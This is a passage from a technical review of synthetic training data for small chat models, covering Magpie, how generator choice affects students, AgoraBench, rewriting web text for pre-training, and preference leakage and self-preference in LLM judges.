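Preference tuning changed the chat scores much more than any choice of SFT data. The team had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each of 100,000 questions. A reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question became the chosen and rejected replies for DPO. The student's AlpacaEval score doubled to 45.5%, and its Arena-Hard score rose to 35.9%. Both were far above the scores of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had written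 all the text. The extra information came from the reward model's rankings. How much of the gain people would notice is uncertain, because the reward model and the GPT-4 judge may favor some of the same qualities in a reply.

Training the student on the two-exchange version of the dataset made no clear difference. It scored 23.0% on AlpacaEval and 15.5% on Arena-Hard, compared with 22.7% and 14.9% when trained on single exchanges. Both benchmarks use single requests, so they couldn't have measured an improvement in follow-up behaviour.

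Magpie text from the 70B Llama model also worked for training Qwen students. Xu and colleagues compared three such students with Alibaba's own instruct versions. On AlpacaEval, the 4B student scored 9.1% against 5.9% for Alibaba's version, while the 1.5B and 7B students scored within half a point of Alibaba's. These runs can't show whether a Qwen generator would have been better.

### One set of questions, twenty generators

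*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, varied only the model that answered the questions. The team took 100,000 Magpie questions from Llama 3 8B Instruct, collected answers from 19 open models, and trained five small base models on each set of answers. They tested a twentieth generator, GPT-4, separately with one student. In an appendix, they repeated part of the experiment with a larger student, Llama 3.1 8B.

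The table gives the average of each student's length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores, calculated from the published results for four of the students.

| Generator of the answers | Gemma 2 2B student | Qwen2.5 3B student | Llama 3.2 3B student | Llama 3.1 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.5 | 8.8 | 4.4 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.3 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 18.0 |
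| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 12.9 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 10.9 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 11.5 | 14.9 | 9.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 6.7 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 9.0 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 11.7 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 30.3 |

The main result of Xu and colleagues, which they call the Larger Models' Paradox, is that a larger generator doesn't always produce a better student than a smaller one from the same family. Llama 3.1 405B is a much stronger model than the 70B version, yet its answers were no more useful for training. Some of these differences are too small to interpret. When the team retrained one student on four random samples of 80,000 questions, its average score ranged from 12.5 to 13.4, and the gaps between the 70B and 405B generators are often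 smaller than that. One student not shown in the table also did slightly better with the 405B. The results are good evidence that returns diminish as generators get larger, but weaker evidence that very large generators do harm.

The comparison with the 70B version matters more for anyone choosing an 8B generator, and here the larger size did help. Answers from Llama 3.1 70B produced a better student than those from Llama 3.1 8B every time, and the same was true of the two Llama 3 generators. This differs from Magpie's result with unfiltered conversations, where each model had answered its own questions.

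The choice of model family mattered even more. Llama 3 8B Instruct was among the weaker generators for every student that learned from it. Gemma 2 2B, a quarter of its size, produced clearly better students, as did Gemma 2 9B, which fits on the same hardware as a Llama 8B model. Xu and colleagues, who developed Magpie, seem to have drawn the same conclusion, since they used Gemma 2 9B to answer the questions for the chat models they released later.

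### Compatibility between generator and student

To explain the paradox, Xu and colleagues compare a large model's answers to a university textbook in a primary school. The answers may be excellent but too different from a small student model's own text for it to learn from them. If so, the best generator may depend on the student model.

The best evidence that a generator's value depends on the student comes from pairs in the same model family. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct was an unremarkable generator for Gemma and Llama students, but it was the best one for the Qwen2.5 3B base model, from which Alibaba had made it. Gemma 2 2B also learned most from its own instruct version. As Xu and colleagues point out, this has little practical use for someone who only wants a capable chat model, since the instruct version already exists. It matters more in alignment research, where researchers often train a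 student on its own text deliberately.

The advantage of a related generator did not extend to Llama students. The Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 14.2 when trained on answers from its own instruct version, compared with 24.6 on answers from Gemma 2 9B and 22.3 on answers from Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama 3.2 3B student also did worse with every Llama generator in the table than with Gemma 2 2B. A generator related to the student can help, but evidently not enough to make up for answers that the judges like less.

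Training a student on every candidate is expensive, so the team looked for a way to rank generators in advance. Their compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR) combines the quality of the answers with a penalty for answers that the student finds unlikely:

$$\mathrm{CAR}(D,\theta)=\frac{r(D)}{1+\beta\,L(D,\theta)}$$

Here $D$ is a set of answers from one generator, and $r(D)$ is their average score from a reward model. $L(D,\theta)$ is the average loss of the student's base model, with parameters $\theta$, on those answers before any training. The loss is low when the base model already assigns the text high probability. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the team used $\beta=3$.

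Suppose one generator's answers have an average reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.7. The first set scores $10/(1+3)=2.5$, and the second scores $9/(1+2.1)\approx 2.9$. CAR therefore ranks the second generator higher, even though the reward model scores the first one's answers higher. The formula works only for positive rewards, because a larger penalty would raise the score if the reward were negative.

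The team tested CAR by comparing its ranking of the generators with their ranking by students' actual results. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, CAR averaged 0.889 over the five students and the reward alone averaged 0.871, so the compatibility term added very little. Most of the gain came from the Qwen2.5 3B student, and for Llama 3.2 3B the agreement fell slightly. A smaller reward model averaged only 0.804 on its own, and the compatibility term didn't improve that average. A developer who can take only one precaution should probably use a good reward model.

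The GPT-4 result suggests another reason for caution. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3.1 on a different set of 100,000 questions, many of them from people. The model scored an average of 5.7 when trained on GPT-4's answers, 8.6 on Llama 3 70B's, 14.9 on Gemma 2 9B's and 16.2 on Qwen2.5 72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 came last because its answers were shorter and the judges rated them lower. If they are right, generators do well in these experiments partly because they write in a style that GPT-4 rates highly as a judge, and people might rank the generators differently.

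The sampling method made a smaller difference. When Gemma 2 9B wrote five answers per question and a reward model picked the best, two students gained 0.2 and 0.7 points over ordinary sampling. Training on the worst of the five lowered their scores by 1.6 to 1.8 points. Higher temperature and top-p also helped somewhat, which suggests that Magpie's practice of always taking the most likely token was not ideal.

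### AgoraBench and the performance gap recovered

Answering given questions is only one of the jobs a generator may have. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, introduced AgoraBench, which covers three:

- Writing new examples. The generator sees a few existing questions with their answers and writes more.
- Answering. The generator receives questions and writes only the answers.
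- Improving. The generator receives complete examples and makes the question, the answer or both better.

Each job is done in maths, code and instruction following (general requests to an assistant). In each of the nine settings, every generator produced 10,000 examples from the same prompt and source data. The team trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the unfiltered examples.

They report the performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares the student's improvement with what Meta achieved by its own post-training of the same base model:

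$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{base}}{\text{instruct}-\text{base}}\times 100$$

Suppose the base model scores 40 on a test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 80, and the student scores 50. The student has closed 10 points of the 40-point gap, so its PGR is 25%. A student that outscores Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a PGR above 100%, and one that scores below the base model has a negative PGR. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is also the generator, a PGR of 100% means that the student matches its generator.

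| Performance gap recovered (%) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples, maths | 20.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| New examples, code | 73.6 | 23.4 | 12.6 | 58.7 | 55.7 |
| New examples, instruction following | 46.1 | 40.1 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Answers, maths | 46.7 | 29.0 | 31.7 | 23.0 | 27.6 |
| Answers, code | 28.5 | 44.5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
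| Answers, instruction following | 30.3 | 12.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Improvement, maths | 21.9 | 15.7 | −11.8 | −21.8 | −1.7 |
| Improvement, code | −8.8 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 15.4 |
| Improvement, instruction following | 7.1 | 21.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Average | 29.5 | 23.6 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 15.9 |

On average, Llama 3.1 8B did better than the 70B and 405B versions, at a fraction of the price. Kim and colleagues conclude that it is one of the generators that best balance cost and performance. But its average depends heavily on one result, the 55.7% for new code examples. Without that setting, the 8B and 405B models would be almost level, at 11.0% and 11.1%. The 70B model was slightly better than the 8B at writing new code examples, but it fell behind on average because its attempts to improve maths examples made the student much worse. Without the maths improvement setting, the 70B model would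 lead the 8B by 18.6% to 18.2%.

It isn't clear why the 405B model did so badly at writing code examples. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the 405B model's answers higher than the 8B model's (3.7 against 2.5 out of 5) and rated the two models' questions equally difficult. Nobody would have predicted from either rating that the 8B model's examples would recover four times as much of the gap.

Kim and colleagues found no strong relation between how well a model solves problems and how well it generates training data. Their overall comparison covered six generators, too few to detect anything but a very strong relation. They also tried to predict the 54 individual results from nine measures, including answer quality, the answers' perplexity under the student, question difficulty and the variety of the text. Together, the nine measures explained about a third of the variation. Training a student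 on a generator's text is currently the only dependable way to find out whether the text is useful.

### What AgoraBench implies for dialogue

None of the nine settings involves multi-turn conversation. Instruction following is the closest, and the three Llama models were similarly weak at it. When they wrote new examples, they recovered between 6% and 8% of the gap, compared with 46.1% for GPT-4o. When they only answered questions, they recovered about 5%, compared with 30.3%. Replacing the 8B model with a Llama model fifty times as large would have gained almost nothing, so parameter count alone can't explain GPT-4o's advantage. Something in the style or content of GPT-4o's text probably matters, though some of the advantage may come from a GPT-4 judge's preference for text from a related model.

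The 15.9% average is a poor guide for a developer who needs general assistant dialogue, because it comes mostly from code, where tests can check whether a program works. Conversations have no such test, and the 8B model did poorly on the nearest equivalent.

These results seem hard to reconcile with Magpie, where text from an 8B model brought the student level with the official instruct model on AlpacaEval. The obvious difference is that Kim and colleagues used only 10,000 examples. The version of Llama may also matter. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B student on 100,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it scored 12.6% on AlpacaEval, whereas Kim and colleagues list 24.2% for the instruct model itself. The two teams may have run the benchmark differently, but this suggests that Magpie's result does not automatically carry over to the next version of the same model.

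Generating more data can sometimes compensate for using a cheaper model. Kim and colleagues found that, in code, up to 50,000 new examples from the 8B model could outperform 10,000 from GPT-4o. In instruction following and maths, it was GPT-4o mini that overtook GPT-4o in this way.

The prompt also made a large difference. The team had spent more than two hours refining each prompt by trial and error. With prompts for new examples written in under ten minutes instead, the 8B model's average fell from 22.8% to 16.3%. Requiring the output in JSON, a structured data format, reduced it to 14.2%. Code scores fell most, from 55.7% to 31.4%. The gap between two prompts for the same model was thus larger than the gap between the 8B and 70B models with the same prompt. Developers often request whole dialogues in a structured format because it makes the turns easier to separate, but they may do better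 to let the model write freely and have a program add the structure afterwards.

The generators in AgoraBench and in the twenty-generator study date from 2024 or earlier. Neither includes the newer small models now used for much of this work, such as Qwen3.5-9B, and a ranking in which Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 beat Llama 3.1 may not hold for their successors.

### Inventing text and rewriting it

Researchers who prepare text for pre-training often have a generator rewrite something a person wrote, which is easier than inventing new examples. The generator might turn a web page into a clear encyclopaedia-style article or a list of questions and answers. Three studies of this kind of rewriting varied the size of the generator, and all found that the gains level off at a small size.

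In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages. They mixed each model's output into ordinary web text, in shares from 0.5% to 20%, trained 1-billion-parameter students from scratch on the mixtures, and measured how well the students predicted unseen text. Text from the 8B model consistently produced better students than text from the 3B model. Text from the 70B model was about as good as the 8B's in the question-and-answer format and consistently worse in the encyclopaedia style.

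Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, found that a generator with 3 billion parameters gave most of the benefit of training on rewritten text. They work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation, and the paper presents the company's method, BeyondWeb. They trained 1-billion-parameter students on equal amounts of web text and rewritten text, and tested them on 14 benchmarks. Average accuracy was 45.5% without rewritten text, 47.3% with a 1B generator, 48.8% with a 3B and 49.2% with an 8B.

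*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, April 2026) is the most recent of the three. It used Google's Gemma 3 in five sizes to turn web pages into maths problems with worked solutions. A student of 1.2 billion parameters had an average benchmark score of 13.8 with the 270-million-parameter generator, 15.3 with the 1B, and between 14.7 and 15.1 with the 4B, 12B and 27B. A student of 6.2 billion parameters did not benefit from the largest generator either, scoring 16.9 with the 1B and 16.7 with the 27B.

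The thresholds of 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters may differ partly because newer small models can replace larger old ones, but the studies also used different prompts, formats and measures of success. A demanding prompt can raise the threshold even within one study. When Niklaus and colleagues had Gemma 3 plan and reason about each page before rewriting it, the 4B model did better than the 1B, 14.6 to 13.7.

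### Why rewriting needs a less capable generator

Rewriting is easier mainly because the source supplies the facts. The generator has to interpret a page and restate it, but needs no prior knowledge of the subject. When a model writes a text from scratch, every fact comes from its parameters, and a small model can store fewer facts and makes more mistakes.

The source text also supplies variety. A million different web pages lead to a million different rewrites, even if the model handles each one the same way. A model that writes from scratch must get all its variety from random sampling or varied instructions. The failure of Self-Instruct in the Magpie comparison shows what can happen when the instructions add too little.

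Kang and colleagues used one generator, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, both to rewrite web pages and to invent textbook chapters from keywords. Students trained on rewritten text alone did about as well as students trained on web text, while those trained on invented textbooks alone did clearly worse. With large amounts of data, students trained on one part rewritten text to two parts web text reached a given level of performance five to ten times faster than students trained on web text alone. The same share of textbooks helped only after about 20 billion tokens of training, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks remained worse than web text alone.

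Maini and colleagues found that a student trained on web pages that an 8B model had only summarised did about as well as one trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories. Mixtral 8x7B, a considerably larger model, generated Cosmopedia.

If rewriting takes little knowledge, general ability should be a poor guide to choosing among small generators, and two of the studies found this. Maini and colleagues compared four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest benchmark scores but produced the best student, although the four students were within one percentage point of each other. Niklaus and colleagues found larger differences among six families of models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 had the highest average, 16.6, and Qwen3 had the lowest, 14.5. SmolLM2's developers had included rewriting tasks in its post-training,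 which probably gave it an advantage.

Another possible cause is the uniformity of Qwen3's outputs. In a sample of 1,000 maths rewrites, 115 of Qwen3's outputs began with identical text, while SmolLM2 never used the same opening more than three times. Niklaus and colleagues call this uniformity template collapse and argue that it gives the student less to learn from. Qwen3 followed the instructions every time in that sample, whereas only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. Across generators, however, they found a modest negative correlation (−0.29) between consistent formatting and the student's results. A developer who chooses a generator by how reliably it follows the format may therefore pick the wrong one.

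But variety doesn't matter equally for every kind of student. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated comments on YouTube videos with either a single model or a mixture drawn from 35. The single-model comments were the least varied, and human comments the most. The team then trained classifiers to recognise emotions in real comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.64 when trained on human data, 0.63 on single-model data and 0.62 on data from several models. Fairly repetitive text may be enough to teach a classifier which words signal anger or surprise, but a student that has to write conversation also learns the text's openings and phrases.

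### Rewriting as a source of dialogue

A generator can also produce dialogue by rewriting a human-written article, forum thread or transcript as a conversation. Kang and colleagues did something similar with their question-and-answer format, in which the 8B and 70B generators performed about equally. However, they warn that their findings may not apply to synthetic dialogue, and they measured how well students predict text, which is very different from conversing well.

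The improvement settings in AgoraBench are the closest test after pre-training, since the generator starts from an existing question and answer. The 8B model averaged 5.6%, close to GPT-4o's 6.7% and above both larger Llama models. In instruction following, it recovered 3.0% of the gap and GPT-4o recovered 7.1%. The difference between them was much larger when they wrote new examples, but it shrank mainly because GPT-4o's result was much lower in the improvement setting. The 8B model also did worse at improving examples than at writing new ones. The source text in this setting was questions and answers from the web, and rewriting them taught the student little about being an assistant.

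The safer lesson from the pre-training studies may be to mix generated and original text. In all four formats that Niklaus and colleagues tested, students did better with half rewritten and half original web text than with rewritten text alone. The difference was small for maths problems (15.3 against 15.2) and large for tutorials (14.3 against 12.3). The original text mostly restored performance on tests of everyday language and common sense, which the rewritten text had weakened. Tripto and colleagues also saw a small benefit from mixing. Their classifier's score rose from 0.64 to 0.66 when they added generated comments to human ones. For dialogue, the equivalent would be to keep some real conversations in the training set, even if an 8B model writes most of it.

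## When the generator, the filter and the judge are related

GPT-4 judges produced most of the chat scores in these training comparisons, and other models had often already rated or filtered the training data. If those models share an origin, they may also favor the same qualities, including some that people would not value. A dataset can then pass several checks that are less independent than they look.

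### The models behind Magpie

Magpie is a useful case because Xu and colleagues name the model they used for each job. The table lists the models for Magpie-Air, the dataset they generated with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Job | Model | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions and answers | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B base model |
| Rating the questions | Llama 3 8B Instruct | The generator itself |
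| Scoring answers for the filter | FsfairX | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Ranking answers for preference tuning | ArmoRM | A reward model made from Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Checking safety | Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 |
| Judging the trained student | A GPT-4 model | OpenAI |

The model page for FsfairX, sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1* (2024), lists Llama 3 8B Instruct, which generated the Magpie-Air conversations, as its base model. The filter for Magpie-Air used FsfairX to score each generated answer and the Llama 3 base model's answer to the same question. It kept a conversation only if the instruct model's answer scored higher. The reward model used to compare the generator with its base model was therefore built from the generator.

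ArmoRM also derives from Llama 3 8B Instruct, but less directly. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* by freezing the network of an existing reward model and training new output layers on top. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had made that earlier model in *RLHF Workflow*, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct because no other suitable version was available to them at the time. The earlier model and FsfairX have nearly the same chat scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models. They may be versions of one model, in which case Magpie's two reward models, FsfairX and ArmoRM, are hardly separate checks.

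The safety model, Llama Guard 2, was also built on Llama 3, according to *Meta Llama Guard 2 8B*, a description on the hosting site Featherless. It flagged less than 1% of the conversations, mostly for specialised advice, such as medical or legal. None of the published filter settings uses its labels, so it did not affect which conversations were selected.

Models with a common ancestor can still judge differently. RewardBench contains pairs of replies in which one is better than the other. When Dong and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B Instruct to choose the better reply, it was right on 93.6% of the ordinary chat pairs but only 44.3% of the hard ones, which is worse than chance. After training as a reward model, the same network reached 65.1% on the hard pairs, and ArmoRM reached 76.8%. The reward models had evidently learned to make many judgments that their ancestor could not make when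 prompted.

### Testing whether the relationships mattered

Because a model might favour its own text, Xu and colleagues also had Qwen2 7B Instruct, from a different developer, rate the Magpie-Air questions. It rated both their quality and their difficulty higher than Llama 3 8B Instruct did.

This is reassuring but weak evidence, because Qwen2 might rate any set of questions highly, and the comparison included no human-written questions to check that. The two models could also give similar ratings overall but differ on which questions to keep. Most importantly, the test covered only questions. Nobody replaced FsfairX or ArmoRM with an unrelated reward model to see whether the filter would keep the same answers.

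In another experiment, Qwen2 7B Instruct answered the filtered questions in place of Llama. The student's AlpacaEval score fell from 22.7% to 15.0%, and its Arena-Hard score from 14.9% to 13.7%. Xu and colleagues conclude that Magpie depends little on which model writes the answers, but that seems too strong when one score fell by a third. The comparison also favoured Llama, because the filter had chosen these questions partly by the length and reward scores of Llama's answers.

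The final judge was a GPT model, so it came from a different model family than the generator, but it was related to ArmoRM. Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM to predict ratings from eight datasets, and GPT-4 wrote the ratings in the largest, UltraFeedback. This link could account for part of the student's large gain from preference tuning. However, paid human annotators rated another of the datasets, so ArmoRM did not learn only GPT-4's preferences, and no experiment separates the influence of GPT-4's ratings from that of the human ratings.

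### Preference leakage

In Magpie, related models selected the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, study a related judge at the other end of the process, where it scores the finished student. Preference leakage is the inflation of a student's score because the judge is related to the generator of the student's training data. By their definition, the score must be higher than an equally capable but unrelated judge would give. They distinguish three kinds of relationship:

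- The generator and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, either because a developer fine-tuned one into the other or because one learned from the other's output.
- Both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The main experiment tests the first kind. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, by SFT on each set of answers. The three generators then judged the students in pairs on the questions from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

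Suppose $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student trained on generator $i$'s text. The preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right),\qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2},\quad A_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

Here $A_i$ is the average win rate of student $i$ over the two judges. The score shows how far each judge places its own student above that average.

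The paper works through an example with Mistral students on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, which is 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, while GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%. Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentage differences, 18.4%. The choice of judge also decided which student won in this example.

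Both judges read the same answers, so a real difference in quality between the students mostly cancels out. But the formula treats the average of the two judges' results as fair, which may be wrong. The score would be the same if GPT-4o were neutral and the whole disagreement came from Gemini.

### Why one pair shows almost no leakage

Each leakage score in the table is an average over the two benchmarks. The table includes a further test in which Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

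| Pair of generators, also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 doesn't appear to be due to chance. Three repetitions with the Mistral students gave average scores of 0.5% on Arena-Hard and 0.2% on AlpacaEval, and the score was not significantly above zero for either student model.

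The evidence is against the explanation that the GPT-4o and Llama students wrote too similarly for the judges to favour either set. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to identify which generator's student had written an answer, and it was right 82.4% of the time. If the GPT-4o and Llama students had been indistinguishable, even the best possible classifier could have reached only about 67%, assuming equal numbers of answers from each student.

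Li and colleagues suggest that generators differ in how distinctive their text is. They had three people compare students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and used the majority verdict as a reference. Gemini deviated from this reference most in favour of its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama 3.3. This order is tentative because, with only 100 questions, each human win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

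Even if Llama 3.3 has a low bias, that alone can't explain a score near zero. If GPT-4o favoured its own student and Llama 3.3 were neutral, the two judges would disagree and the score would be positive. A score near zero means they gave similar verdicts, so either both were close to neutral on this pair or Llama 3.3 shared GPT-4o's bias. The second possibility is more troubling, because a developer who replaced a GPT-4o judge with Llama 3.3 would get the same result and might take it as confirmation. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating agreement between models as independent verification, and proposes testing whether models make the same errors.

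### What makes the leakage larger or smaller

Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests with GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the most leakage, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an average.

Putting an intermediate model between the judge and the student reduced leakage surprisingly little. The team used Mistral students already trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's text to write answers, then trained new Mistral students on those answers. The leakage score was 19.3% when the intermediate models answered the original prompts and 22.3% when they answered new ones, compared with 23.6% for direct training. This result matters most for small open generators because someone might use one partly to avoid any connection with a GPT judge, but the generator may itself have learned from GPT text, and its developer may not have said so.

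Belonging to the same model family had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of the closely related GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score was 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%. The older models are also weaker judges, though, and a judge that chooses more erratically would show less leakage however closely it was related to the generator.

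Smaller students tended to gain more from a related judge, although not in every case:

| Student family | Leakage score, by student size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 26.8% (1B), 24.5% (3B), 23.4% (8B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.1% (0.5B), 30.6% (1.5B), 35.4% (3B), 27.2% (7B), 27.9% (14B) |
| Qwen3 | 31.8% (0.6B), 30.2% (1.7B), 24.1% (4B), 25.7% (8B), 25.6% (14B) |

Li and colleagues suggest that a small model mainly learns recurring features of its training text, such as formatting, and less of the content. The Qwen3 results show that leakage also affects student models from 2025. However, the original generators were all large commercial models or had 70 billion parameters. The test with an intermediate Mistral model comes closest to testing a small generator.

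The team varied the related generator's share of the data from 10% to 70%, filling the rest with human-written answers or answers from many other models and keeping the total at 30,000. Leakage rose with the related generator's share, and they found no threshold below which it was safe. Keeping some human conversations in the training set should therefore reduce leakage without eliminating it.

The student's training method made the largest difference. In a separate experiment, the generators only chose the better of two replies instead of writing them. DPO on those choices gave a leakage score of 5.2%, against 23.6% for SFT on the generators' own text. A student can evidently pick up a generator's preferences from its choices alone, but it picks up more from training on the generator's text. Magpie's link between GPT-4's ratings, ArmoRM and the GPT judge resembles training on choices, though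 a reward model that picks the best and worst of five answers may influence the student more than a choice between two.

### Self-preference and the liking for length

Preference leakage is easy to confuse with self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises earlier work in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Leakage doesn't seem to depend on such recognition. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on its data, and the judges did about as well as guessing, with accuracies from 41% to 53% on single answers.

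The judges apparently respond to style without identifying its source. When the team had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers to neutralise their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Much of the disagreement between that pair must therefore have another cause.

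Self-preference is harder to measure than early studies assumed. A strong model that always rates its own answers above a weak model's may be right, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early measurements for confusing this with bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task without correct answers and controlled for quality and each judge's strictness. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, even if the label was false.

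*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a less reassuring result, using a ratio in which values above 1 indicate self-preference. Judges may favour text they find easy to predict, so the study compared outputs of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, which covers medical questions. On the coding tasks, it rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. Hiding the author's name may therefore be enough for some tasks but not for all.

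Length bias is different because a judge with this bias favours long answers whoever wrote them. Magpie's filter, which favoured long answers, raised the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate of the student trained on the 70B model's text by 7.3 points, but only about half of that gain remained after correcting for length.

Reward models have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's ratings, including those meant to measure other qualities, rose with verbosity. They subtracted a penalty from each rating $r_i$:

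$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The correction holds on average for that dataset, but some of the bias could return with a different set of questions.

Judges also differ in how strongly they favour longer text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found no length bias in one of them, Skywork. These differences make leakage harder to measure. If two judges have the same length bias, it cancels out of the leakage score. But if one has a stronger bias and its own text is longer, the difference will look like favouritism towards its student.

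### Remedies and what they leave uncorrected

The obvious remedy is an unrelated judge. *CoEval* (2026) uses a panel of judges and leaves out any made by the same company as the model under test. Leaving them out had no measurable effect in its data, which it presents as evidence that a varied panel already works, though there may have been little bias to remove. The rule is also too narrow for students trained on synthetic dialogue. GPT judges could still score a Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's text, because Mistral made the student. The rule would also have to exclude relatives of the generator, including any model whose text the generator had learned from. Even then, unrelated judges can share a bias toward long or tidily formatted responses.

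Another approach is to keep the related judge and correct its verdicts. Li and colleagues tested this on comparisons that people had already judged. They measured what they call error bias, which is the share of cases in which GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related side minus the share in which it wrongly favoured the other. Error bias was 17.8 points without correction.

- Warning the judge against favouritism left it at 18.3, paraphrasing the text at 18.7, and applying one overall correction to every verdict at 20.7.
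- Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced it to 15.6.
- Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from similar examples and adjusts each verdict accordingly, reduced it to 7.3.

Contextual calibration needs a separate set of examples resembling the new ones, and it left about two-fifths of the bias in place. The paper also describes the test data in two ways. In one, the related student's competitor is GPT-4 itself, so the figures would partly measure self-preference. It is odd that paraphrasing failed, because neutralising style roughly halved the leakage for one pair in the earlier rewriting experiment. Ordinary paraphrasing may keep too much of the original style.

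Human ratings avoid the problem of related models, but people disagree. The three annotators in the leakage study agreed 78.6% of the time on average. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that such disagreement makes human labels an unreliable standard for testing judges. A developer can reduce the effect of random disagreement by collecting more ratings, but synthetic data was supposed to avoid that cost. A small human-rated sample is still useful for checking whether a model judge ranks two students in the right order, provided the difference between them is large.

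Tasks with checkable answers are the most secure against favouritism, provided the developer runs the code or compares the final number with a known solution. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematical questions and more on writing and programming. Although code can be tested by running it, a language model compared the answers in this experiment. Most conversation has no such test, so a developer of dialogue models still needs some form of judgement.

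## What a student takes over from the generator's style and biases

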